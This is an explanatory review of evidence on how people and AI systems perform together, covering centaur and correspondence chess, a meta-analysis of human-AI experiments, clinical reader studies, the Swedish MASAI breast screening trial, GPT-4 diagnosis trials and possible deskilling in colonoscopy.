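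Engines kept improving, and AI Impacts found a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of normal progress. In November 2013, shortly after his book appeared, Cowen himself wrote that a turning point might be near. *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013) quotes him as reporting that some commentators thought people no longer added anything in 90-minute games, though they still did when they had a day for each move.

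The 2014 tournament tested this at 90 minutes a game, plus 15 seconds a move. After 18 of 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines playing alone. They won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5. If the two groups were equally strong, one of them would lead by at least this much in decisive games about one time in ten. The centaurs also had White, which moves first, in 54 of the games, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. If they had played White and Black equally often, their share of the points would have been about 54%. Against one private engine on very powerful hardware, they only broke even, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

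In 2014 centaurs still had a small advantage, which may have been luck. Many accounts are more definite. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* states that engines alone had passed centaurs by the mid-2010s and that people were "just adding noise". ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* claims that the centaur is still the strongest player, and that even AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program, would have struggled to win one game against it. Settling the dispute would take many games between centaurs and current engines on equal hardware.

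### Draws in correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. If people with enough time still add something to an engine's play, it should be visible in these games.

Decisive games used to be common in correspondence chess. Hans Berliner finished the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses (Edwards, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*). Jon Edwards won the 32nd (2020–2022) with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* counts 119 draws in that championship's 136 games. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. He may have stopped playing for reasons other than his positions, since a commenter in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of those games and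 found the final positions even. Excluding his games, 116 of 120 were draws, or 97%. A contributor to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no decisive games in the next championship. Draw rates were lower in the 2007 freestyle final (62%) and the 2014 tournament (about 67%).

Edwards thinks winning takes more than having the best computer. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he describes his new opening moves and long manoeuvres as human ideas that he checked by computer, and he rates engines as weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. Against Sergey Osipov, his long-term plan was to induce Black to push one pawn all the way down the board, then attack on the other side. It took him 37 moves to get the pawn to advance part of the way. The next step would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn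 move, which is enough for a player to claim a draw, so he changed plans. The game was drawn after 119 moves.

The draws show that one centaur can no longer beat another, but not that the person contributes nothing. An entrant who thinks hard and one who copies an engine's moves may both draw every game, so their results would look the same. When *Can the world correspondence champion beat Stockfish* (Chessqueen, 2023) proposed a match that would give Stockfish 24 hours a move, the correspondence player Stephen Ham forecast nothing but draws. If he is right, engines no longer make mistakes serious enough for a person to turn into a win.

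### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein built teams from two chess programs instead of a person and an engine. One, Maia, learned from human games and imitates a strong club player rated about 1900. The other, Leela, learned only by playing itself. When they chose different moves, a "manager" picked which one the team played. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. The table gives the average score per game when Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

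| Who picked the move | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Stockfish as manager, looking one move ahead | 0.478 |
| Stockfish as manager, best result with deeper search | 0.501 |
| A manager trained on the results of the team's games | 0.544 |
| An "oracle" that simulates how the game would continue | 0.799 |

All the managers achieved synergy, meaning that the team beat both of its members. Stockfish at its deepest setting would have scored 0.942 playing its own moves, but it was a mediocre manager. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to its evaluating each move as if a player of its own strength would continue the game, when in fact weaker players would. The trained manager was given only the position, not the proposed moves, and learned which partner to trust in each kind of position. The amateurs of 2005 credited part of their success to the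 same sort of knowledge about their engines.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired Maia with stronger versions of Leela. With a moderate gap in strength, the Stockfish manager and the trained manager still produced some synergy. With larger gaps, only the oracle did. It used Maia's moves sparingly, which suggests that Maia could help in a few decisive positions that the other managers could not identify. No real player can use the oracle's method, because it requires a working copy of the opponent. The experiment included no people. Leela also played without looking ahead, which made it much weaker than the engines that correspondence players use.

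### Is synergy only a phase?

The argument that human-engine teams were a passing phase is that people helped engines by making up for particular faults, such as a short horizon, a gap in the opening moves or poor use of the clock. As programmers and faster hardware removed those faults, people had less to correct but just as many chances to interfere. Licklider also expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. According to Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov describes the contest between people and chess machines as a few years of struggle followed by lasting machine dominance. Edwards sees correspondence chess as an early warning and expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under the same pressure within a decade.

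Kasparov told Tyler Cowen in *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (Conversations with Tyler) that any game covers only a very limited area of human intelligence. *Our Deep Blue Moment* (Persuasion) draws an optimistic lesson from chess, predicting that the lawyers and doctors of 2050 will be much better than today's because they will work with AI. But professional players kept their careers because tournaments ban engines and audiences want to watch people. Someone who needs a contract has no similar reason to prefer one that a lawyer helped to write.

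The stronger reply is that chess differs from the work people would delegate. Chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, so nobody has to brief an engine or explain what counts as winning. A program can score every game, so developers can train an engine on millions of games, and Stephen was able to test an opening hundreds of times before a match. A manager who asks for a market report may not know what she wants until she has read a draft, and she may know things about the client that appear in no file. Better engines removed the need for a person to watch for problems beyond their search depth, but the manager would still have to give a better model that information. She may still make the report worse by overruling the model when it is right.

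Work that a program can check, such as well-tested code or a formal proof, resembles chess much more than a market report does. If synergy between people and AI is brief anywhere outside games, it will probably be in this kind of work.

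## The review of 106 experiments on people working with AI

Most jobs lack the rating lists and thousands of recorded games that chess has. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of how people and AI perform together on other tasks, meaning that it statistically combines the results of separate experiments. A search for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those papers reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several versions of an AI system or measured more than one outcome.

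The review included only papers that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. This excluded the many studies that never test the AI alone, and any task that people and AI can do together but one of them cannot do alone.

### Better than the person, worse than the better partner

The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the human-AI pair scored 2.3 points lower than what the researchers compared it with.

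| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

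On average, people did better with AI than alone, but person-AI pairs did not outperform the better of the two working alone. Where the AI was the stronger partner, pairs beat the person by an effect size of 0.74 and fell short of the AI by 0.54, which put them roughly three-fifths of the way from the person's level to the AI's.

Two examples come from one paper, which used the same interface and pool of participants for two tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people working with the AI 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people working with the AI 90%. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

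That guess is reasonable, but part of the pattern may have a simpler cause. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Someone who ignores the AI completely scores the same as she would alone. The pair therefore does as well as its better member if she is stronger than the AI, but if the AI is stronger, the pair falls short of it by the full difference between their scores.

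The review also compared decision tasks with creation tasks. In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether or not a video is a deepfake. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a summary or an image. Relative to the better partner alone, pairs did significantly better in creation tasks than in decision tasks. But only 34 of the 370 results concerned creation, and in those the average difference between the pair and the better partner was not clearly different from zero. MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), therefore overstated the finding when it reported that pairs were often better than either partner at creative tasks.

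Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit human-AI pairs because such tasks combine different kinds of work. A good report, for example, needs knowledge that only the person may have and routine paragraphs that the AI can write equally well. In most of the decision experiments, however, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average g was +0.22, but it came from four results, and the interval of −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to support a conclusion.

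### When overruling the AI pays

The reason strong AI systems are hard to improve on is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an AI is right with probability a. A person reviews its answers, correcting a share h of its errors and spoiling a share f of its right answers. The pair's accuracy is then:

a + (1 − a)h − af

The pair beats the AI only if the errors she corrects, (1 − a)h, outnumber the right answers she spoils, af. Rearranging gives:

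h / f > a / (1 − a)

If the AI is 90% accurate, the right-hand side is 9. There are nine right answers for every wrong one, so the person must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 99% accuracy, she must be more than 99 times as likely. If she corrects half of the errors, she can spoil up to 5.6% of the right answers at 90% accuracy without lowering overall accuracy, but only 0.5% at 99%.

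The clerk who reviewed 100 expense claims had an AI that was right on 85. To beat it, she needed the share of its errors she corrected to be more than 5.7 times the share of its right answers she spoiled. She corrected five of its 15 errors (33%) and spoiled eight of its 85 right answers (9.4%), a ratio of 3.5. If she had overruled the AI every time she disagreed with it, the ratio would have been only 2.0 and she would have scored 70, the same as on her own. She had some sense of when to defer to the AI, but not enough to beat it.

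The AI was 73% accurate on both the hotel reviews and the birds. To improve on it in either task, the share of its wrong answers that people corrected had to be more than about 2.7 times the share of its right answers that they spoiled. The AI got 27% of the bird pictures wrong, and the pair scored 17 points higher than the AI, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, even if they spoiled nothing. With the hotel reviews, they spoiled at least 5.5% of the right answers, and more if they corrected any errors. People improved on the AI only with the birds because they knew much more about birds than about fake reviews.

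Some errors also do more harm than others. If correcting an error prevents k times as much harm as spoiling a right answer causes, the required ratio is k times smaller. For a 99% accurate AI and k = 20, it falls from 99 to about 5. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where a person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she catches the rare but very damaging errors.

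*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of the condition. For synergy, the pair must correct more errors than it introduces, compared both with the AI's answers and with the person's. The paper includes counts from seven clinical data sets in which clinicians answered, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts.

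| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | h/f | h/f needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
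| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 7.6 | 2.7 |

Clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone in the last three tasks, which are also the three in which the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. The meta-analysis found the same pattern, but there are only seven data sets here, and five of them used simulated AI advice.

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee MRI results do not fit that explanation well. The radiologists corrected 66% of the AI's errors, while the endoscopists who looked at colorectal lesions corrected 42%. The radiologists failed because they trusted the AI too little. When the AI was right, they still got 20% of the cases wrong, compared with 5.5% for the endoscopists.

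### Different errors and different information

A pair can achieve synergy only if the partners make different errors. The clerk and her AI could have reached 93 because they were both wrong on only seven claims. If all 15 of the AI's errors had been among the 30 claims she got wrong, she could not have scored above 85, the AI's own score, however well she chose between their answers.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) describes a mathematical model that Steyvers and colleagues built in 2022. The model combines a person's confidence with an AI's and gives conditions under which a person and an AI do better than two people or two AI systems. One condition is that the person's errors and the AI's are not too strongly correlated. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026)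 reports that synergy is well documented when a formula combines judgments that people and AI have made independently. So despite the poor results in the meta-analysis, people may have useful knowledge to add but combine it badly with the AI's.

Knowing each partner's overall accuracy does not help much. If the clerk knows only that the AI gets 85% of claims right and she gets 70%, her best policy is to accept the AI's answer every time, which gives 85%. Donahue and colleagues (2022) studied rules that give each partner a fixed weight and found cases in which no such rule can produce synergy. Campagner and colleagues argue that real experts can judge the AI's answer case by case instead of applying fixed weights.

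To do that, a person needs information that the AI lacks or uses badly. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The clerk has the same kind of advantage if she remembers that the office closed early on the day of a suspicious taxi receipt. Such exceptions are uncommon by nature, and people make mistakes when they see them too often.

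It also helps if each partner, human or AI, is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Psychologists call the extent of this difference metacognitive sensitivity. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a finding that a less accurate AI can be the better partner if its confidence is a better guide to its errors. A user could then accept its confident answers and spend her time on the doubtful ones.

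Guo and colleagues also argue that when the correlation between two partners' errors is above a certain threshold, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better partner. The general idea is plausible, since partners who fail on the same cases can seldom correct each other's mistakes. But their simple formula for the threshold holds only when both partners do little better than guessing, and their explanation of what happens at higher accuracy contradicts the formula. The result also does not cover conversations in which the partners arrive at an answer that neither had at first, which is how many people use language models.

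All of this assumes that the person knows roughly how good the AI is. With a new model or an unusual task she often doesn't, and Byun and Wilder work out what she can then safely gain. They compare the pair with the person alone, so their result concerns augmentation. She can be sure that some use of the AI's forecasts will improve on her own only if:

γ < δv

Here γ is the largest overlap she thinks possible between her errors and the AI's, δ is the weakest link she thinks possible between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is error. If the errors tend to go in opposite directions or don't overlap, any dependable link to the truth is enough. If they do overlap and half of the variation in her forecasts is error, δ must be more than twice γ. A very good forecaster has a v close to zero, so even a small overlap may leave her without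 a safe way to use the AI.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between people's errors and the model's was 0.22 on 43 social science experiments and 0.96 on a benchmark of questions about future events. The second figure may be misleading, because people's average squared error on the benchmark was 0.514, about twice what answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlations to −0.34 on the experiments and 0.50 on the benchmark. No other prompt made a correlation negative. On the experiments, combining the contrarian forecasts with people's gave a squared error about 6% lower than the best predictions possible from people's forecasts alone.

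### Explanations, first answers and feedback

Much of the research on overreliance has tried to reduce it by having the AI explain itself, in the hope that people will notice when its reasons are bad. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly affected how human-AI pairs performed. According to Guo and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had already found in an experiment that explanations do not reliably help when the person and the AI are equally accurate.

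The condition for overruling suggests why. An explanation raises h/f only if it looks worse when the AI is wrong than when it is right. If it is equally persuasive in both cases, the person accepts more of the AI's answers, so she spoils fewer right ones but also corrects fewer wrong ones. The clerk can check an explanation that a receipt is dated two days after the trip ended, but not one that the claim resembles other invalid claims. Campagner and colleagues also warn that explanations can increase deference because they are persuasive. They would prefer the AI to show how reliable it is on the case at hand or offer alternative hypotheses.

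Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they can't simply copy it. The clinicians in the seven data sets all worked this way, and their results suggest that it can lead people to reject good advice. They resisted bad advice fairly well, giving a wrong final answer in 25% of the cases where only their first answer was right, but they also gave a wrong final answer in 53% of the cases where only the AI was right. This varied a lot between groups. When the AI was right and their own first answer was wrong, radiologists reading knee scans kept their answer 84% of the time, while endoscopists looking at colorectal lesions did so 23% of the time. There was no comparison group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so we can't tell how much of this reluctance to switch came from committing first.

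People in the experiments might also have relied on AI badly because they had little chance to learn when it was reliable. In a reanalysis that first appeared in December 2025, Berger and colleagues reviewed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis. The typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and participants got feedback on whether the answers were right in only 10 of the 74 papers. A clerk who never finds out which claims were invalid can't learn that the AI is unreliable on, say, foreign receipts.

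The average g against the better partner was +0.12 in studies with feedback and −0.17 in those without. The difference was larger where the AI explained its answers, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This fits the idea that people can use explanations once they have learned which ones go with wrong answers. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and the interval for their average ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No study gave feedback to only some of its participants, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Berger and colleagues say experiments are needed to settle the question.

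Feedback may be harder to get at work than in a laboratory. A programmer can test code within minutes, but a firm may never discover that it paid a false expense claim. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly when feedback is late or noisy.

### Older classifiers and newer language models

The experiments in the meta-analysis varied widely. Participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and some studies measured accuracy on 500 images while others used 15. The I² statistic was 97.7%, which means that nearly all of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular workplace. The figure of +0.64 may be too high, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies in which the pair beat the person alone were more likely to be published.

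Most of the AI systems were classifiers or other predictive models rather than language models, and the results seemed to be improving towards the end of the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction. A reader could reasonably have expected newer systems to produce synergy, especially as the researchers had singled out creative work with generative AI as promising.

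The same team's follow-up does not support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at experiments with generative AI (the kind that produces text or images). By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever partner was better alone by 0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20, which was still statistically significant.

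Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, can be used to measure synergy, because the other experiments never tested the AI alone. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the AI systems in them were probably less advanced than those on sale in October 2026. If newer models are more accurate, people now need an even higher ratio to improve on them.

For the follow-up, Vaccaro and colleagues delegated work to AI agents, which searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper. This agent also found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes from the 30 papers it checked. The researchers call their own checks a sanity check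 and want larger, independent ones.

In the newer data, explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone. This isn't evidence of synergy, because when the AI is the stronger partner, anything that persuades people to accept more of its answers can improve their score without raising it above the AI's.

Dividing the work seems more promising. In experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, pairs compared more favorably with both the person alone and the better partner alone than pairs in other experiments did. A person who never reviews the AI's part can't change its right answers to wrong ones, but also can't correct its errors. The finding is tentative because it compares different experiments and the researchers tested many such factors. It also doesn't show how to decide who should do which part. Another group tested this in 2026 by dividing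 1,886 questions between people and a language model.

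## Doctors and AI in breast screening and diagnosis

Medical researchers have tested both dividing the work between doctors and AI and having a doctor review the AI's answers. In a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI system scored images for risk, and the score determined whether one doctor or two read them. This approach did well. In most other medical studies, the doctor sees the AI's opinion on every case before deciding, and the results range from large gains to none.

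### How the Swedish trial sorted mammograms

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 to 24 months. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists, doctors who interpret medical images, read each mammogram. An earlier meta-analysis found that the second reader detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. This is a small gain for twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

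The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A computer randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and the second could see the first's assessment. In the other group, the AI system Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of mammograms would get each score.

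| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |
| Above 9.8 (about the top 1%) | Two, told to recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm | Yes |

The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read the images once before turning on the marks. They could then clear each woman, recall her for more tests or refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. The AI never cleared or recalled anyone by itself.

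Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so that the better readers would not all read the same group. They knew which group they were reading. The researchers deliberately showed them the scores, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and look harder at high-risk ones.

### More cancers found, with 44% fewer readings

The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The table combines the screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

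| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Cancers that appeared after a clear result | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

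With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers and raised only seven more false alarms, while doing 44% fewer readings. Their working hours could fall by less than that, because checking the AI's marks may make each reading take longer.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers usually have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore met the standard, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

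The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. In total, the AI group had 420 cancers and the control group had 355. Randomly assigned groups should have about the same number, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 50. Without AI, radiologists would probably have found some of the extra cancers at a later screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding and treating those is overdiagnosis.

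The types of cancer found suggest that much of the gain was useful. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group did not have more of the slowest-growing cancers confined to the milk ducts. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

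After the first 80,000 women, the AI group had only 20% more cancers detected than the control group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the advantage later grew because the radiologists may have learned to use the AI better. Subtracting the earlier counts from the final ones gives roughly 7.2 cancers per 1,000 for the remaining women in the AI group and 4.6 in the control group, down from 5.1 among the first 80,000. Learning to use the AI cannot explain the fall in the control group, which did not use it, so at least part of the change was probably chance.

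Sorting explains the saved work but cannot by itself explain the extra cancers detected, since removing one reader from 92% of the mammograms would not help anyone find more. The gain must have come mainly from the scores, the marks and the instruction about the top 1% that the AI gave the radiologists. Because MASAI tested sorting and advice together, its design cannot separate their effects.

It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it could not measure synergy. But the radiologists were selective in acting on the AI's scores. The AI assigned its highest score to 3,800 women, more than three times as many as the radiologists recalled. Even in the top-risk group, they recalled only 39%.

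Results elsewhere depend on how the programme uses AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, false alarms fell by about a third, and reading fell by a third. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither was a randomized trial, so other differences may have contributed. A Spanish study kept both readers and gave them AI. They also found more cancers, but they did no less reading and recalled more women.

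### When good predictions do not help radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested advice without any sorting. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients, so the answers did not affect anyone's care. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray. The AI, trained on about 250,000 X-rays, gave a probability for each possible disease. Because most chest diseases have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the combined judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

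The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Its predictions did not improve their performance on average, even though the radiologists moved their own estimates towards them, but access to the clinical history did. The predictions improved performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologists were unsure of their own assessments, but did harm when the radiologists were confident.

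Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. This raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI's prediction, taken alone, is also four times as common in patients with pneumonia. If it came from an unrelated test, the odds would rise again to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the AI has only picked up the same shadow, the probability is still 31%.

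One simple way to write the radiologist's estimate is:

odds = (1/9) × 4 × 4^w

Here w is the weight she gives the AI. If w is 1, she treats it as a fully independent test, and if w is 0, she ignores it. If w is 0.5, she gets odds of 8 to 9, or 47%. That is too low if the AI's result is based on new evidence and too high if it is based on the same shadow she saw. She can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still count some of its evidence twice.

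Agarwal and colleagues show that a radiologist whose only mistake is giving the AI's prediction too little weight still benefits from it, because she moves in the right direction, though not far enough. Counting the same evidence twice is more harmful because it can move her further from the truth than she was without the AI.

The researchers then calculated who should diagnose each patient, given the AI's prediction and the cost of radiologists' time. The best choice was usually either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely the radiologist with AI. This result depends on radiologists continuing to make mistakes when they combine the information. If they combined it correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI, so better training could change the recommendation.

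A later paper, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), compared these data with a new experiment and found underweighting in both. Its estimates suggest that people give an AI more weight the more accurate they believe it is.

Such beliefs may change with experience on the job. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans of real patients as a hospital system introduced AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others rejected almost none.

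The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun to check it less carefully. Agreement rates cannot distinguish between the two. Some evidence suggests that the radiologists were often wrong when they disagreed with the AI. When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. But treatment might have dissolved some of those clots, and doctors do not choose patients for follow-up scans at random.

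Radiologists can also trust an AI too much. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Their accuracy was about 80%, but it fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

### GPT-4 and written cases

A doctor can discuss a diagnosis with a language model, which might help her see why its diagnosis differs from hers. An early randomized trial found little benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use the usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced.

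Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The score covered the final diagnosis, the findings for and against each possibility, and the proposed next steps. Part of the gap might exist because a model can write all of that out every time, while a doctor with ten minutes may leave out what seems obvious to her, but the trial did not test this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with GPT-4 took an average of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

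Another possible explanation was that the doctors did not know how to question the model well. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later randomized trial, followed up on that suggestion by giving participants a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working with a doctor on a diagnosis.

A separate trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested doctors' decisions about how to manage a patient's care, not their diagnoses. It gave 92 doctors five written cases and again let half of them use GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra thinking time.

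The two trials conflict less than they appear to. In the diagnostic trial, the confidence interval for GPT-4's effect ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial was too small to rule out a gain of 6.5 points. It provides stronger evidence that the doctors scored well below the model than that the model didn't help them.

Newer systems working alone have done better on written cases. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Microsoft-affiliated researchers in which a system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because the cases were exceptionally difficult and the doctors were generalists who could not search for information or consult colleagues.

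Written cases also leave out part of a doctor's job, because someone has already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen what to include. Excellent performance on such cases therefore doesn't show that a model can collect the information itself. Training doctors about AI also doesn't make its advice safe to use. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had received such training.

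### Colonoscopy and the possible loss of skill

Case-by-case advice has worked better in colonoscopy, where a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can flag suspicious spots during the examination. Sánchez reports a randomized trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the shares were 29.1% and 20.3%. These trials measured what doctors found in real patients, but not whether fewer patients later developed cancer. A further randomized trial under ordinary working conditions found no benefit.

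Doctors who get used to AI help might become worse at finding adenomas without it. A 2025 multicentre study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began to use it routinely. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A commentary in the same journal called this the first real-world clinical evidence consistent with doctors losing skill through AI use.

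Margondai and colleagues summarise the objections to that reading. The study was observational and included only 19 doctors. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for adenomas. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had become much less skilled.

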